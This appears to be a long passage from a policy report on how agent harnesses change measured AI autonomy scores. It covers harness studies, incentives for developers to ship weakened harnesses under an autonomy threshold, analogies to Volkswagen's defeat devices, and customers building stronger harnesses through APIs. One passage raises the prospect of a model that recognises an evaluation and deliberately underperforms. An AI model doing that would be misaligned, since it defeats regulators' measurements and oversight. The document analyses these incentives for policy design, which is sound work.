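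*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest gap between harnesses in a pre-registered study. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in ReAct and 84% in a harness that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

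This 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in the provider's software. Counting those as failures shrinks it to 14 points. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two harnesses, so the comparison mixes the design of the loop with the quality of the tools.

Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their harness. On the harder questions, however, Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured harnesses than the smaller Claude models did. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models across seven harnesses and 274 office and programming tasks. Its results fit the prediction better, since models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, ranged from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in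 OpenCode.

OpenCode was the best of the seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B in that study. On Liu and Han's 445 tasks, it was the worst of three for the same model, by 8 to 9 points. A good match between a model and a harness may therefore hold only for some tasks or settings.

### Dividing the variation

Statisticians have a standard way to separate these influences. One writes the score of model m in harness h as

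score(m, h) = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is the model's average score over all harnesses minus the overall mean. The harness effect is the same difference for a harness, averaged over all models. The interaction is how much better or worse a model and harness do together than their two averages would predict. If the researcher repeats each run, a further term captures the variation between repeats.

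In their paper on disclosing the harness, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no error recovery and no way to shorten a long history. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. Their grid shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
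|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The overall mean score is 58.1. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the model effect is about +0.1 and the harness effect is +5.1, so the predicted score without an interaction is 63.2. The actual score is 65.5, which leaves an interaction of +2.3. The shares of the total variation come from squaring each effect and summing the squares over the nine cells. The harness accounts for 88% of the variation, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. With only the averages of the two runs, the interaction also includes some chance variation. GPT-5.4 scores highest in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one.

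Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did the same with five models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, running everything three times, and got nearly the opposite result. The model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and chance differences between runs for 18%.

Both results can be right, because the shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers test. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard and built three harnesses to be very different from one another. Wang and colleagues picked models of quite different strength and used finished products as harnesses. Adding a very weak model to the first study would raise the model's share without changing how any harness works.

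A regulator usually assesses one model, so a statement such as "the harness accounts for 88% of performance" is of little use to them. They need the spread in that model's scores across harnesses, in points. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the spread is 8.5 points for both GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and 13 for GLM-5.1.

### Why the studies disagree

The variance between harnesses depends partly on how bad the worst one is. Without the minimal harness, the average variance between harnesses in Zhang and colleagues' grid falls by about half, from 18.5 to 9.0. Sometimes a harness scores badly only because of the adapter that connects it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

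Scores also differ because agents stop at different points in different harnesses. Wang and colleagues measured how often each harness produced an answer in two of their four kinds of task. For a given model, that rate differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses, but on questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. OpenCode's deficit in Liu and Han's study had a similar cause. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes hit the limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 attempts ended there, all but one of them in failure. In cases like these, the model may well be able to do the task, but the harness ends the attempt before it can finish.

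Much of the interaction probably depends on how well the model fits the harness. Developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself, as Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent software. This training may be why a plain loop is now often enough, but it can also tie a model to the harness it was trained in. Liu and Han mention models that lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them out of the harness that had supplied their training examples. None of the four models that *SciWorkBench* tested in both harnesses came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so each ran in another company's software both times.

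Small interface details can lower a model's score. Some harnesses save space by hiding tools behind a search function, so the model has to find a tool and then call it through a special command. Wang and colleagues saw models find the tool but call it directly by name, which the harness rejected. Turning off this feature in a harness called Hermes raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 17% to 50% on 12 browser tasks.

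Task length matters mainly when a harness lacks a feature that long tasks need. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so most modern harnesses summarise older history before the total exceeds that limit. Wang and colleagues built a test harness in which they could disable this summarising, and set the limit at about 65,000 tokens. Turning summarising off made almost no difference on short medical calculations. On long browser tasks, it cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 44% to 5%, because the history exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 attempts. *BankerToolBench* also has long tasks but shows almost no gap between its three harnesses, all of which are mature products.

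Finally, a benchmark can be too easy to reveal a difference. Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of Liu and Han's easier tasks in every harness, so a better harness could add little. This is a serious limitation for a regulator, because the models most likely to approach an autonomy threshold are also the ones that already solve nearly all the tasks in the benchmarks.

### From points to hours

Most of these studies report success rates, while Docket's limit is a time horizon. The curve given earlier converts one into the other. Docket completes half of 3-hour tasks. If β is 1, an agent with an 8-hour horizon would complete 1/(1 + 3/8) of them, or 73%. A customer's harness would therefore have to add 23 points on 3-hour tasks to bring Docket's model up to the limit. A gain of 8 points, the most that Vats and Golev saw, would give a horizon of 4.1 hours, and a gain of 14 points would give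 5.3 hours.

On these assumptions, replacing one competent harness with another would usually leave Docket below the limit, although a gap as large as Starace's 28 points would be enough to reach it. The result depends on the shape of the curve. If success fell more slowly with task length (β = 0.6), a gain of 15 points would be enough.

The distance from the limit matters even more. A product with a measured horizon of 7 hours would need only about 3 more points on 7-hour tasks to reach 8 hours. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. A single test near the limit would therefore be weak evidence of which side the product is on, even if the harness never changed.

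The evidence supports the shipped-product test best when a capable developer has tried to make the product work well and the result is far below the limit. METR's comparison and most of the controlled studies fit that description. Their harnesses come from companies and volunteers who want high scores, or at least satisfied users. The studies don't cover what customers might achieve by tailoring a harness to one kind of work, or by using a program to search for better ones automatically.

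They also don't measure how badly a model could score in a deliberately weakened harness. Some kinds of weakening seem to have little effect. In separate tests, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, and used a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on the 45 hard tasks, presumably because it could do the same work by other means.

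A model has no such way around a harness that stops it. The lowest scores in this literature were mostly accidents or side effects: the 19.1% from a poor adapter, GPT-5's 12% in the Generalist, and the 5% after Wang and colleagues turned off summaries. A developer who wanted a low score could easily get a lower one. If Docket's harness ended every session after 20 steps instead of pausing for approval, Docket would fail every task that needs more than 20 steps, however capable its model was.

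## Why a developer might ship a weak harness

Pausing every 20 steps doesn't lower Docket's time horizon, and ending every session at step 20 would ruin the product. A developer who wanted a lower score would look for a setting in between that lowers the measurement a lot, loses few sales and has some other plausible purpose.

### Settings that lower measured autonomy

A developer can adjust six kinds of setting without changing the model. They differ in how much weakening them would harm the product and in how easily an outsider with access to the model could restore what the developer left out.

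| Setting | Effect on the score | Cost to the product | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on steps or session length | Large once tasks outlast the cap | Long jobs stop halfway | A loop that keeps calling the model |
| Compulsory confirmations | Lower rating on the five levels; no change in time horizon if the evaluator always approves | Someone has to stay nearby | Nothing; a new harness simply omits them |
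| Missing tools | Large only if no remaining tool does the same job | Some kinds of work become impossible | Ordinary software for a browser or command line; sometimes private data or a login |
| No lasting memory | Small on self-contained tasks, larger on projects that span sessions | Users repeat themselves | A file or database for notes |
| Small computing budget | Grows with task length | Worse results on hard tasks, but lower running costs | Money |
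| No parallel agents | Potentially large | Slower work, no second attempts | Software to run several copies, and a way to choose among their results |

Caps and confirmations exist only in the harness's code, so an outsider can remove them by writing a new harness without them. How much they hurt the product depends on how people use it. If Docket's user takes five minutes to notice each of the 15 confirmation requests in a 300-step task, the task takes 75 minutes longer. Somebody at a desk can tolerate that delay, but the need for confirmation rules out overnight work.

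Removing tools is a clumsier way to weaken a harness. Claude Opus 5 did about as well without its file-editing tools or its command line in the tests described earlier. A developer would therefore have to remove nearly every tool that could do the same job, and the product would lose whole groups of customers as a result.

Memory between sessions would barely affect a test like METR's, whose tasks are self-contained. It matters more for projects that last several days, where the user of a product without memory has to explain the background again each morning. An outsider can have the model write notes to a file and read them back the next day.

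A small computing budget is probably the easiest setting for a developer to defend, because it saves money. Any company that charges a flat monthly fee has a reason to limit how many tokens each subscriber uses. An outsider who wants a larger budget can get one by paying for it.

Parallel agents deserve some arithmetic. If a harness makes k independent attempts at a task and can reliably recognise a successful one, its chance of success is

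1 − (1 − P(t))^k

where P(t) is the chance for a single attempt. Docket has a 3-hour time horizon alone. With β = 1 in the earlier curve, two attempts would raise it to 7.2 hours, three to 11.5 and four to 15.9. Three copies of Docket would therefore cross the 8-hour limit with no improvement in the model.

The real gain would be smaller because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason, and picking the right result can be hard unless the task comes with automatic checks. Still, a developer near the limit might find leaving out parallel agents the most useful of the six restrictions. Many customers would hardly notice, and the possible effect on the score is larger than that of most harness changes in the previous section.

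### The developer's choice

Suppose Docket's model could reach a 12-hour time horizon in a strong harness. The developer would earn 100 units a year from a product with that harness, or 85 from a weakened one that stays under the limit. Crossing the limit would cost 40 units, counting the licence, the audits and the sales lost while waiting for approval. The developer also earns *a* units from selling the same model through its API, which the rule does not cover.

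Strong product: 100 − 40 + a = 60 + a

Weak product: 85 + a

The weak product earns 25 more because the developer gives up 15 in revenue to avoid a crossing cost of 40. The API revenue is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect the difference. In general, the developer gains from weakening the product whenever the lost revenue is smaller than the cost of crossing.

The API may reduce how much the developer loses by weakening its harness. Customers who want longer runs can buy access to the model and build their own harness. If 10 of the 15 lost units come back that way, the developer's net loss is 5 units.

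If a regulator tests only the shipped product, stricter duties above the limit give developers more reason to ship a weak harness and stay below it. If the rule bans the strong product, or demands a proof that nobody can supply, as the Future of Life Institute's tier 3 might, the developer earns nothing from the strong product and would accept almost any amount of weakness to stay below the limit.

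But a developer trying to stay under an 8-hour limit has no reason to weaken its harness more than necessary. If customers value each hour of time horizon, a developer with a 12-hour model would aim for 6 or 7 hours, which leaves some margin for measurement error. Docket's 3 hours would be an odd result for such a developer, unless it had only crude ways to weaken the harness.

#### If the rule also covers the API

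Now suppose the regulator also counts what the model can do in customers' harnesses. The developer then owes the 40 units as soon as it sells API access, whatever harness it ships. It has three options:

- Strong product with the API: 60 + a
- Weak product with the API: 85 − 40 + a = 45 + a
- Weak product without the API: 85

Weakening the product while keeping the API open is now the worst way to run the API business, because the developer loses 15 units and avoids nothing. The developer will pay the cost and ship the strong product if its API revenue exceeds 25, and will close the API and keep the weak product if the revenue is lower. Either outcome is much better for the regulator than a weak product sold next to an unregulated API, but customers with legitimate uses for the API may lose it.

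#### If rivals ship strong products

Competition makes a weak harness less profitable. Suppose a rival ships a strong product, and the revenue from Docket with a weak harness falls from 85 to 50. With a strong harness, Docket would still bring in 100, or 60 after the cost of crossing, so the strong version is now the better choice.

But the rival faces the same choice. Suppose that a developer who ships the only strong product takes some of the other's customers and earns 115, or 75 after the cost of crossing. Docket's earnings, leaving out the API, are then:

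| | Rival ships weak | Rival ships strong |
|---|---|---|
| Docket ships weak | 85 | 50 |
| Docket ships strong | 75 | 60 |

If both companies ship weak products, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both ship strong ones. Two identical markets could therefore settle differently, one on weak products and the other on strong ones, though both companies would prefer the weak outcome. If a company could earn more than 125 by shipping the only strong product, the weak outcome would not last, because either company would gain by switching.

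A rival that doesn't have to pay the 40 units could also tip the market toward strong products. If the rule covers only companies that train models, a company that only builds harnesses would be such a rival. But that company may be buying its model from Docket's developer, who would then recover some of the lost revenue through the API and be under less pressure to ship a strong product.

All of these numbers are invented. None of the studies or proposals discussed so far documents a developer weakening an AI product to stay under a legal threshold. The case for expecting it rests on incentives and on what companies have done in other industries.

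### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law has long placed extra duties on firms with at least 50 employees. In the period economists have studied most closely, these firms had to set up and fund a works council, create a health and safety committee and start a profit-sharing plan. Large dismissals were also more expensive for them. In tax records for 2000, far fewer manufacturing firms reported 50 employees than 49.

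Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. In their model, a manager of ability α who employs n workers at wage w produces αf(n), where f rises more slowly as the firm grows. The manager's profit is

αf(n) − wn, if n ≤ 49

αf(n) − τwn − F, if n > 49

τ makes every worker more expensive, and F is a fixed cost. Less able managers would run small firms anyway, and the most able grow past 49 workers and pay the added costs. Those in between stop at 49 because the profit from growing is less than the cost of crossing the threshold. Docket's developer makes the same comparison.

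Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. If AI developers behaved the same way, an autonomy limit would apply to those who profit most from autonomy, while others with equally capable models would stay just below it.

However, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, dispute that most of these firms stayed small. The tax records contain whatever size the employer declares. When Askenazy et al. rebuilt each firm's size from social security records, which employers file for every worker and cannot easily manipulate, the spike at 49 disappeared.

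The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% as their real size approached 50. Some firms declared 49 employees when they had over 20 more. Under-declaring also seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one jumped from about 25% to 60% at a *declared* size of 50, but didn't jump when Askenazy and colleagues used a reconstructed measure of size close to the one in the law. Firms faced practically no penalty for a false declaration, so the duties may have cost the economy much less than Garicano and colleagues estimated.

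The dispute adds an option to the developer's choice. A developer could sell the strong product and report a weak one. If the regulator catches this with probability q and imposes a penalty P, the developer expects

100 − qP

which beats the weak product's 85 whenever qP is below 15. For the French firms, qP was close to zero. A regulator who accepted a developer's own measurements without checking them might get the French result, with low scores on paper and strong products on sale. An outside evaluator who runs the product makes lying harder. That is a real advantage of the shipped-product test, but it leaves weakening as the cheaper way to stay below the limit.

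A weak harness differs from the French case because the model keeps all its ability, and a customer with API access can use it. A firm that really has 49 employees can do only 49 people's work, and its customers cannot add another 20.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

A manufacturer can deceive testers even when they run its product, as Volkswagen did. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times.

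The vehicles were from model years 2009 to 2016, and the EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties and customs claims. That comes to about $7,300 per vehicle, not counting the company's other settlements. P turned out to be very large, so Volkswagen presumably thought q was small.

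Unlike Volkswagen's test results, which were false for cars on the road, Docket's 3-hour result accurately describes what an ordinary customer gets. Docket's harness is weak for everyone, so it doesn't need to detect the evaluator.

This difference affects the remedy. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such "defeat devices" to its checks. A regulator can screen for test detection by varying the conditions and checking whether the product's behaviour changes. Docket would pass, since it pauses at step 20 whether or not anyone is testing it. A closer AI counterpart to Volkswagen's software would be a harness or model that recognised an evaluation and deliberately did worse.

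### Driver-assistance levels

Rules for automated driving raise a further possibility, that the manufacturer's intentions determine the category. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 2, the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does the driving but can prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system handles its own failures within set conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a typical human driver can.

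Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), these levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE considers it not feasible to specify a complete set of tests for verifying a level, so the level depends on the manufacturer's design intent. In 2016, American policy also let manufacturers determine their own systems' levels, and the federal road-safety agency would tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

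Under SAE's classification, a manufacturer can't turn a feature designed for Level 4 into a Level 2 feature by putting a test driver in the seat. An equivalent rule for AI agents would ignore approval prompts that the developer planned to remove at launch but count those it intended to keep.

In California, a manufacturer needs a permit for driving automation at Level 3 and above. In December 2020, Tesla wrote to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about City Streets, a feature that steers the car on ordinary roads. In the letter, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, Tesla said it expected even the final release to remain at Level 2 and promised to obtain any required permits before releasing Level 3 features. Electrek described Tesla as "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated".

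The records support a more innocent explanation at least as well. Tesla had told the DMV in November 2020 that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a March 2021 call, CJ Moore of Tesla said that Elon Musk's public prediction of Level 5 by the end of the year did not match engineering reality, according to notes that the California DMV (2021) released after a public-records request. To reach higher levels, Tesla's cars would need to travel around 1 or 2 million miles between driver interventions.

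The pilot programme then had 824 vehicles, 753 of them driven by employees. The vehicles had covered about 153,000 miles with the feature. Even if no driver had intervened, that distance would have been less than a sixth of the lower figure. Tesla therefore had good reason to call the feature Level 2, even if it also benefited from avoiding a permit.

Tesla gave its customers a different impression. In December 2025, the California DMV decided that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The department said in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still could not. An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla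 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension.

By August 2026, a Tesla could drive itself through San Francisco and past a construction zone, and one Uber driver estimated that they relied on the software about 95% of the time. Tesla had also stopped requiring drivers to touch the steering wheel periodically and instead used a camera to watch them. According to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), the system was still Level 2 because the driver remained responsible throughout.

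This is a useful warning for the five-level certificate, which also depends on the role the developer designs for the user. If an evaluator accepted the developer's account of that role, an agent could improve for years and keep its rating. The comparison is much weaker for a time-horizon limit, because an evaluator measures Docket's time horizon and the developer can't set it by declaring an intention.

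A weak harness is worrying when customers can easily put a stronger one around the same software. Tesla's customers have no easy way to do this, because they get the driving software as part of the car. The records also describe a system that was not yet good enough for Level 3, and they contain no sign that Tesla held the software back to stay at Level 2.

### Telling the motives apart

A regulator might suspect that Docket's developer added the pause every 20 steps to get a lower rating. The pause could also be an honest but clumsy safety measure, or a convenience for people who like to follow the work as it happens. METR saw Codex stop to address a user who wasn't there, so a product designed for interactive use can lose points without anyone intending it.

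Feng and colleagues give several good reasons to keep a capable agent dependent on its user. People learning a skill benefit from doing some of the work themselves. When mistakes would be serious or someone must be legally accountable, close involvement may be worth the delay. Feng and colleagues also expect that an agent designed to consult its user may need a training period with that person before it is fully useful. An evaluator new to such an agent could easily underrate it, even if the developer had good intentions.

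The product and its advertising can provide some evidence of the developer's motive. A safety pause ought to come before a dangerous action, so a pause at a fixed interval is slightly suspicious. It would be more suspicious if the developer let users raise every limit except the one that keeps the score below the threshold, or sold longer sessions in countries without the rule. If Docket's advertisements promised overnight work while its autonomy case described a user approving every 20 steps, the regulator could reasonably ask which was true.

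Timing is harder to interpret. A developer that shortens sessions the month after a law passes may be evading the law or may have taken the legislators' concerns seriously.

A regulator might also look for clustering, as the economists did in France. If many products scored just below 8 hours and very few just above, some developers would probably be aiming to stay below 8. But detecting this takes precise measurements and a lot of products. When Garicano and colleagues modelled errors in recorded firm size, the bulge below 50 employees was visible with a standard deviation of the error of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 15%, but hardly visible at 0.5.

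If METR's uncertainty range for o3 is a 95% interval, it corresponds to an error of about 0.25. That might be tolerable in a sample as large as the French data, which covered about 200,000 manufacturing firms, but Staufer and colleagues' index of widely used AI agents has 30 entries. With so few products, three or four scores of 7 hours could easily be a coincidence.

The best evidence is usually inside the company. Investigators would want to know whether the developer had tested several weakened harnesses against the threshold, whether its own staff used a stronger one, and how employees explained the change to each other. In the diesel case, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. The department's *United States v.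 Volkswagen* adds that IAV, which helped design the software, knew that the cars failed American standards. IAV agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty.

Intent would be harder to prove against an AI developer than it was against Volkswagen, because code that recognises an emissions test and changes the car's behaviour has hardly any innocent purpose, while a step limit has several. Proof of intent might not help much anyway. Garicano and colleagues point out that a French firm can legally avoid the extra duties placed on larger firms by staying small. Similarly, if an autonomy rule sets a limit of 8 hours and a developer's emails reveal a plan to ship a 7-hour product, the developer would still be complying with the rule. A regulator could punish it only if the rule also forbade designing a product to stay under the limit.

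Such a prohibition could easily backfire. Developers would know they might later have to defend every pause, cap and missing tool, and their safest response would be to remove these restrictions, including some that protect users. The motive also matters little to a regulator worried about what customers can build, because the harness gap is the same size whether Docket's developer added the pauses to evade the rule or to prevent accidents.

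## When customers build a stronger harness through the API

Docket's certificate gives a regulator little information about the agents that customers could build if the developer also sold the model through an API.

### What an API customer controls

An API customer decides almost everything about an agent except the model itself. The customer writes the instructions, connects the tools, and chooses what the agent remembers, how often to call the model, when to stop, and how many copies to run at once. The developer keeps control of the weights, the refusals it has trained into the model, and any filters it runs on the text. It also sets prices and rate limits, checks who opens an account, and can close accounts.

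Few of the developer's controls limit autonomy. Refusals depend mostly on the subject of a request. A model trained not to write malware should refuse in a customer's harness too, but it has no reason to refuse step 21 of a bookkeeping job. Rate limits would have to be very low to help. If an agent makes 600 calls over two hours to do a task that takes a person eight, it averages only five a minute, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also make sorting a few thousand emails impractically slow. The developer can't rely on withholding tools either, because a customer's harness can run any command the model writes.

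### A specialist harness that beat Claude Code

An outside harness can outperform the vendor's by a wide margin, at least on specialised work. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 146 problems from spatial biology, which measures how active genes are in different parts of a tissue. In each problem, the agent receives a real dataset as it stood just before one step of the analysis and must reach a conclusion that a program can check, such as which clusters of cells are neurons.

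Workman and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 three times on every problem in each of three harnesses: a basic one, Claude Code, and one from the biology software company LatchBio. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, overall and for four of the seven kinds of task.

| Tasks | Basic | Claude Code | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 146 problems | 38.4 | 48.1 | 61.7 |
| Quality control (discarding bad data) | 21.7 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
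| Identifying cell types | 35.9 | 38.9 | 57.7 |
| Clustering | 33.3 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| Spatial analysis | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

The Latch harness scored 13.6 points above Claude Code and 23.3 above the basic harness. The 95% intervals for Latch (55.3 to 68.1) and Claude Code (40.9 to 55.3) meet only at 55.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. In Claude Code, switching from Opus 4.5 to the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by only 3 points.

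Claude Code had already achieved most of the gain on clustering, and it beat Latch on spatial analysis. Latch's lead was largest on quality control and also relatively large on cell types, where Workman and colleagues think success depends on judgement that scientists rarely write down. For instance, most models discarded cells with fewer than 100 to 200 active genes, although a sensible cutoff for some of these datasets is between 5 and 20. This suggests that the Latch harness helped more by supplying knowledge of the field than by providing a better loop, but the paper barely describes the harness, so this is partly a guess.

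All four authors work at LatchBio, and the paper's main text has no statement of competing interests. They also wrote the problems, and people who know what a benchmark rewards can easily build a harness that suits it, even without meaning to. They kept step and time limits constant within each harness but don't report using the same limits for all three, so more steps or time may explain some of the gap. The exact size of the lead is therefore somewhat doubtful, but its direction is easier to believe, because a company that works with one kind of data will have knowledge that the developer of a general coding assistant has little reason to build in.

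Docket's model needs about 23 more points on 3-hour tasks to reach the 8-hour limit. Customers with a harness as good as Latch's could therefore push the model just past that limit if Docket's own harness was like the basic one, but not if it was like Claude Code.

An outside harness doesn't always outperform the developer's own. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex and only 35.2% in an outside harness called Terminus 2. Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus 2, solving 62.9% there and 58.0% in Claude Code, according to leaderboard figures that Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) quote in *Meta-Harness*. But a regulator has to worry about the best outside harness rather than the typical one, and customers can try as many as they like.

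### Searching for a better harness automatically

Customers no longer have to design each harness by hand. Lee and colleagues had a coding agent do it, in a loop:

1. The search starts with a few existing harnesses and runs the model in each of them on a set of tasks.
2. It saves every harness's code, its score and the full logs of what the model did.
3. The coding agent (Claude Code running Opus 4.6) reads these files, works out why attempts failed, and writes new harnesses.
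4. The search runs the new harnesses on the same tasks, saves the results and returns to step 3.

The search doesn't change the model under test, but it can alter the model's prompts, its memory, how it looks things up and when it stops. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. In a text-classification experiment, the best harness scored 56.7% when the coding agent could read the logs, and 41.3% when the agent could see only code and scores.

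On Terminal-Bench 2, the best harness from the search solved 76.4% of tasks with Opus 4.6, 18.4 points more than Claude Code. Most of that lead existed before the search began, because one of the starting harnesses, the hand-built and publicly released Terminus-KIRA, already scored 74.7%. The search added 1.7 points, which Lee and colleagues measured on the same 89 tasks they had searched on. For a regulator, the 16.7-point gap between Claude Code and Terminus-KIRA is probably more worrying, because any API customer could download Terminus-KIRA for free.

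Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started from almost nothing, a harness with a single command-line tool. Their search could edit seven kinds of component:

- the system prompt
- tool descriptions
- the tools' code
- software that intervenes between steps
- reusable instructions for particular jobs
- helper agents
- long-term memory

GPT-5.4 did the tasks, diagnosed the failures and edited the harness. It had to predict which tasks each edit would fix, and the search undid edits that didn't work. The search ran for ten rounds and took about 32 hours, with two attempts at each of the 89 tasks in each round, or 1,780 attempts in total. GPT-5.4's score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% in Codex.

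Codex stayed slightly ahead on the 30 hardest tasks, solving 56.7% against the full harness's 53.3%. This weakens the result, because an autonomy limit is mostly about hard tasks. But the original bare harness solved 63.3% of the hard tasks when Lin and colleagues added only the evolved memory, which contained 12 lessons from earlier failures. The full harness did worse because its parts duplicated one another's checks and used up the agent's turns.

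A search can also target one narrow weakness. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, noticed that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had the same model write code to check moves in 145 text-based games, and scored the code only on the share of moves that were legal. The code reached 100% in every game, after an average of 14.5 rounds. With this check, Flash won 56% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

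For 16 one-player games, Lou and colleagues had Flash write a program that chose the moves. The program scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 at high effort and cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640. The finished program contains no model, so a rule that requires testing models in harnesses would not cover it.

#### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

A harness that has been improved on one set of tasks may do no better than the original on others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They ran a version of Lin and colleagues' search on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best harness using another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. Across three models, the average score on the new tasks was 63.2% before and after the search. They had switched off a part of the method that collects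 ideas from public harnesses, but a customer could leave it on.

Retrying worked better than searching. When the agent made five attempts at each task and could use the task's own tests to pick a success, its average success rate rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. The search reached 69.7% with the same budget. Five independent attempts with a 67.6% chance each would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the lower rate is further evidence that attempts at the same task tend to fail together.

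The search did much better on unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents rewrite their own memory, tools and instructions as they played. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 this way, compared with 44.3 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, compared with 4.6 in Codex. Part of Terra's gain came from the outside harness it started in, where it scored 21.1 before any rewriting. For Opus 4.8, the starting harness was no better than Claude Code, so the gain came from the rewriting.

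Other studies found gains on ordinary tasks too. *Self-Harness* (2026) tested three models on three benchmarks and improved scores on tasks outside the search in all nine combinations, but it began with a minimal harness and used models that were not at the frontier. In *HarnessX* (2026), GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45.5% to 63.6% in three rounds, then fell to 50.9% after two more, so a customer would have to know when to stop.

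Searching seems to help most when the starting harness is weak or the work is unfamiliar, and least when a good harness already exists for common programming tasks. It also needs tasks that a program can score. A business with one repetitive, easily checked job is in a good position to benefit, and it may not need much data. *HERO* (2026) reused Lee and colleagues' method on four benchmarks, giving it 50 or 100 examples and running it for 4 to 11 rounds.

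### Anthropic's subscription limits

Developers have their own reasons to keep customers in the shipped harness. Anthropic sells Claude by flat monthly subscription and through an API that charges per token. In January 2026 it introduced technical measures to stop outside harnesses such as OpenCode from running on subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said these harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that the company couldn't diagnose. The measures also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company began restoring them.

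Critics suspected that money was the real reason. One user estimated that a month of using Claude Code could easily consume over $1,000 of tokens at API prices, while the most expensive subscription cost $200. Outside harnesses widened the gap because they could run all night without the speed limits in Anthropic's own product.

In April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents continuously. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, attributed the change to limited capacity. The Next Web (2026) estimated that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API access in a day. Axios reported in *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) that subscribers could still run Claude in outside harnesses if they paid for the extra use or switched to the API.

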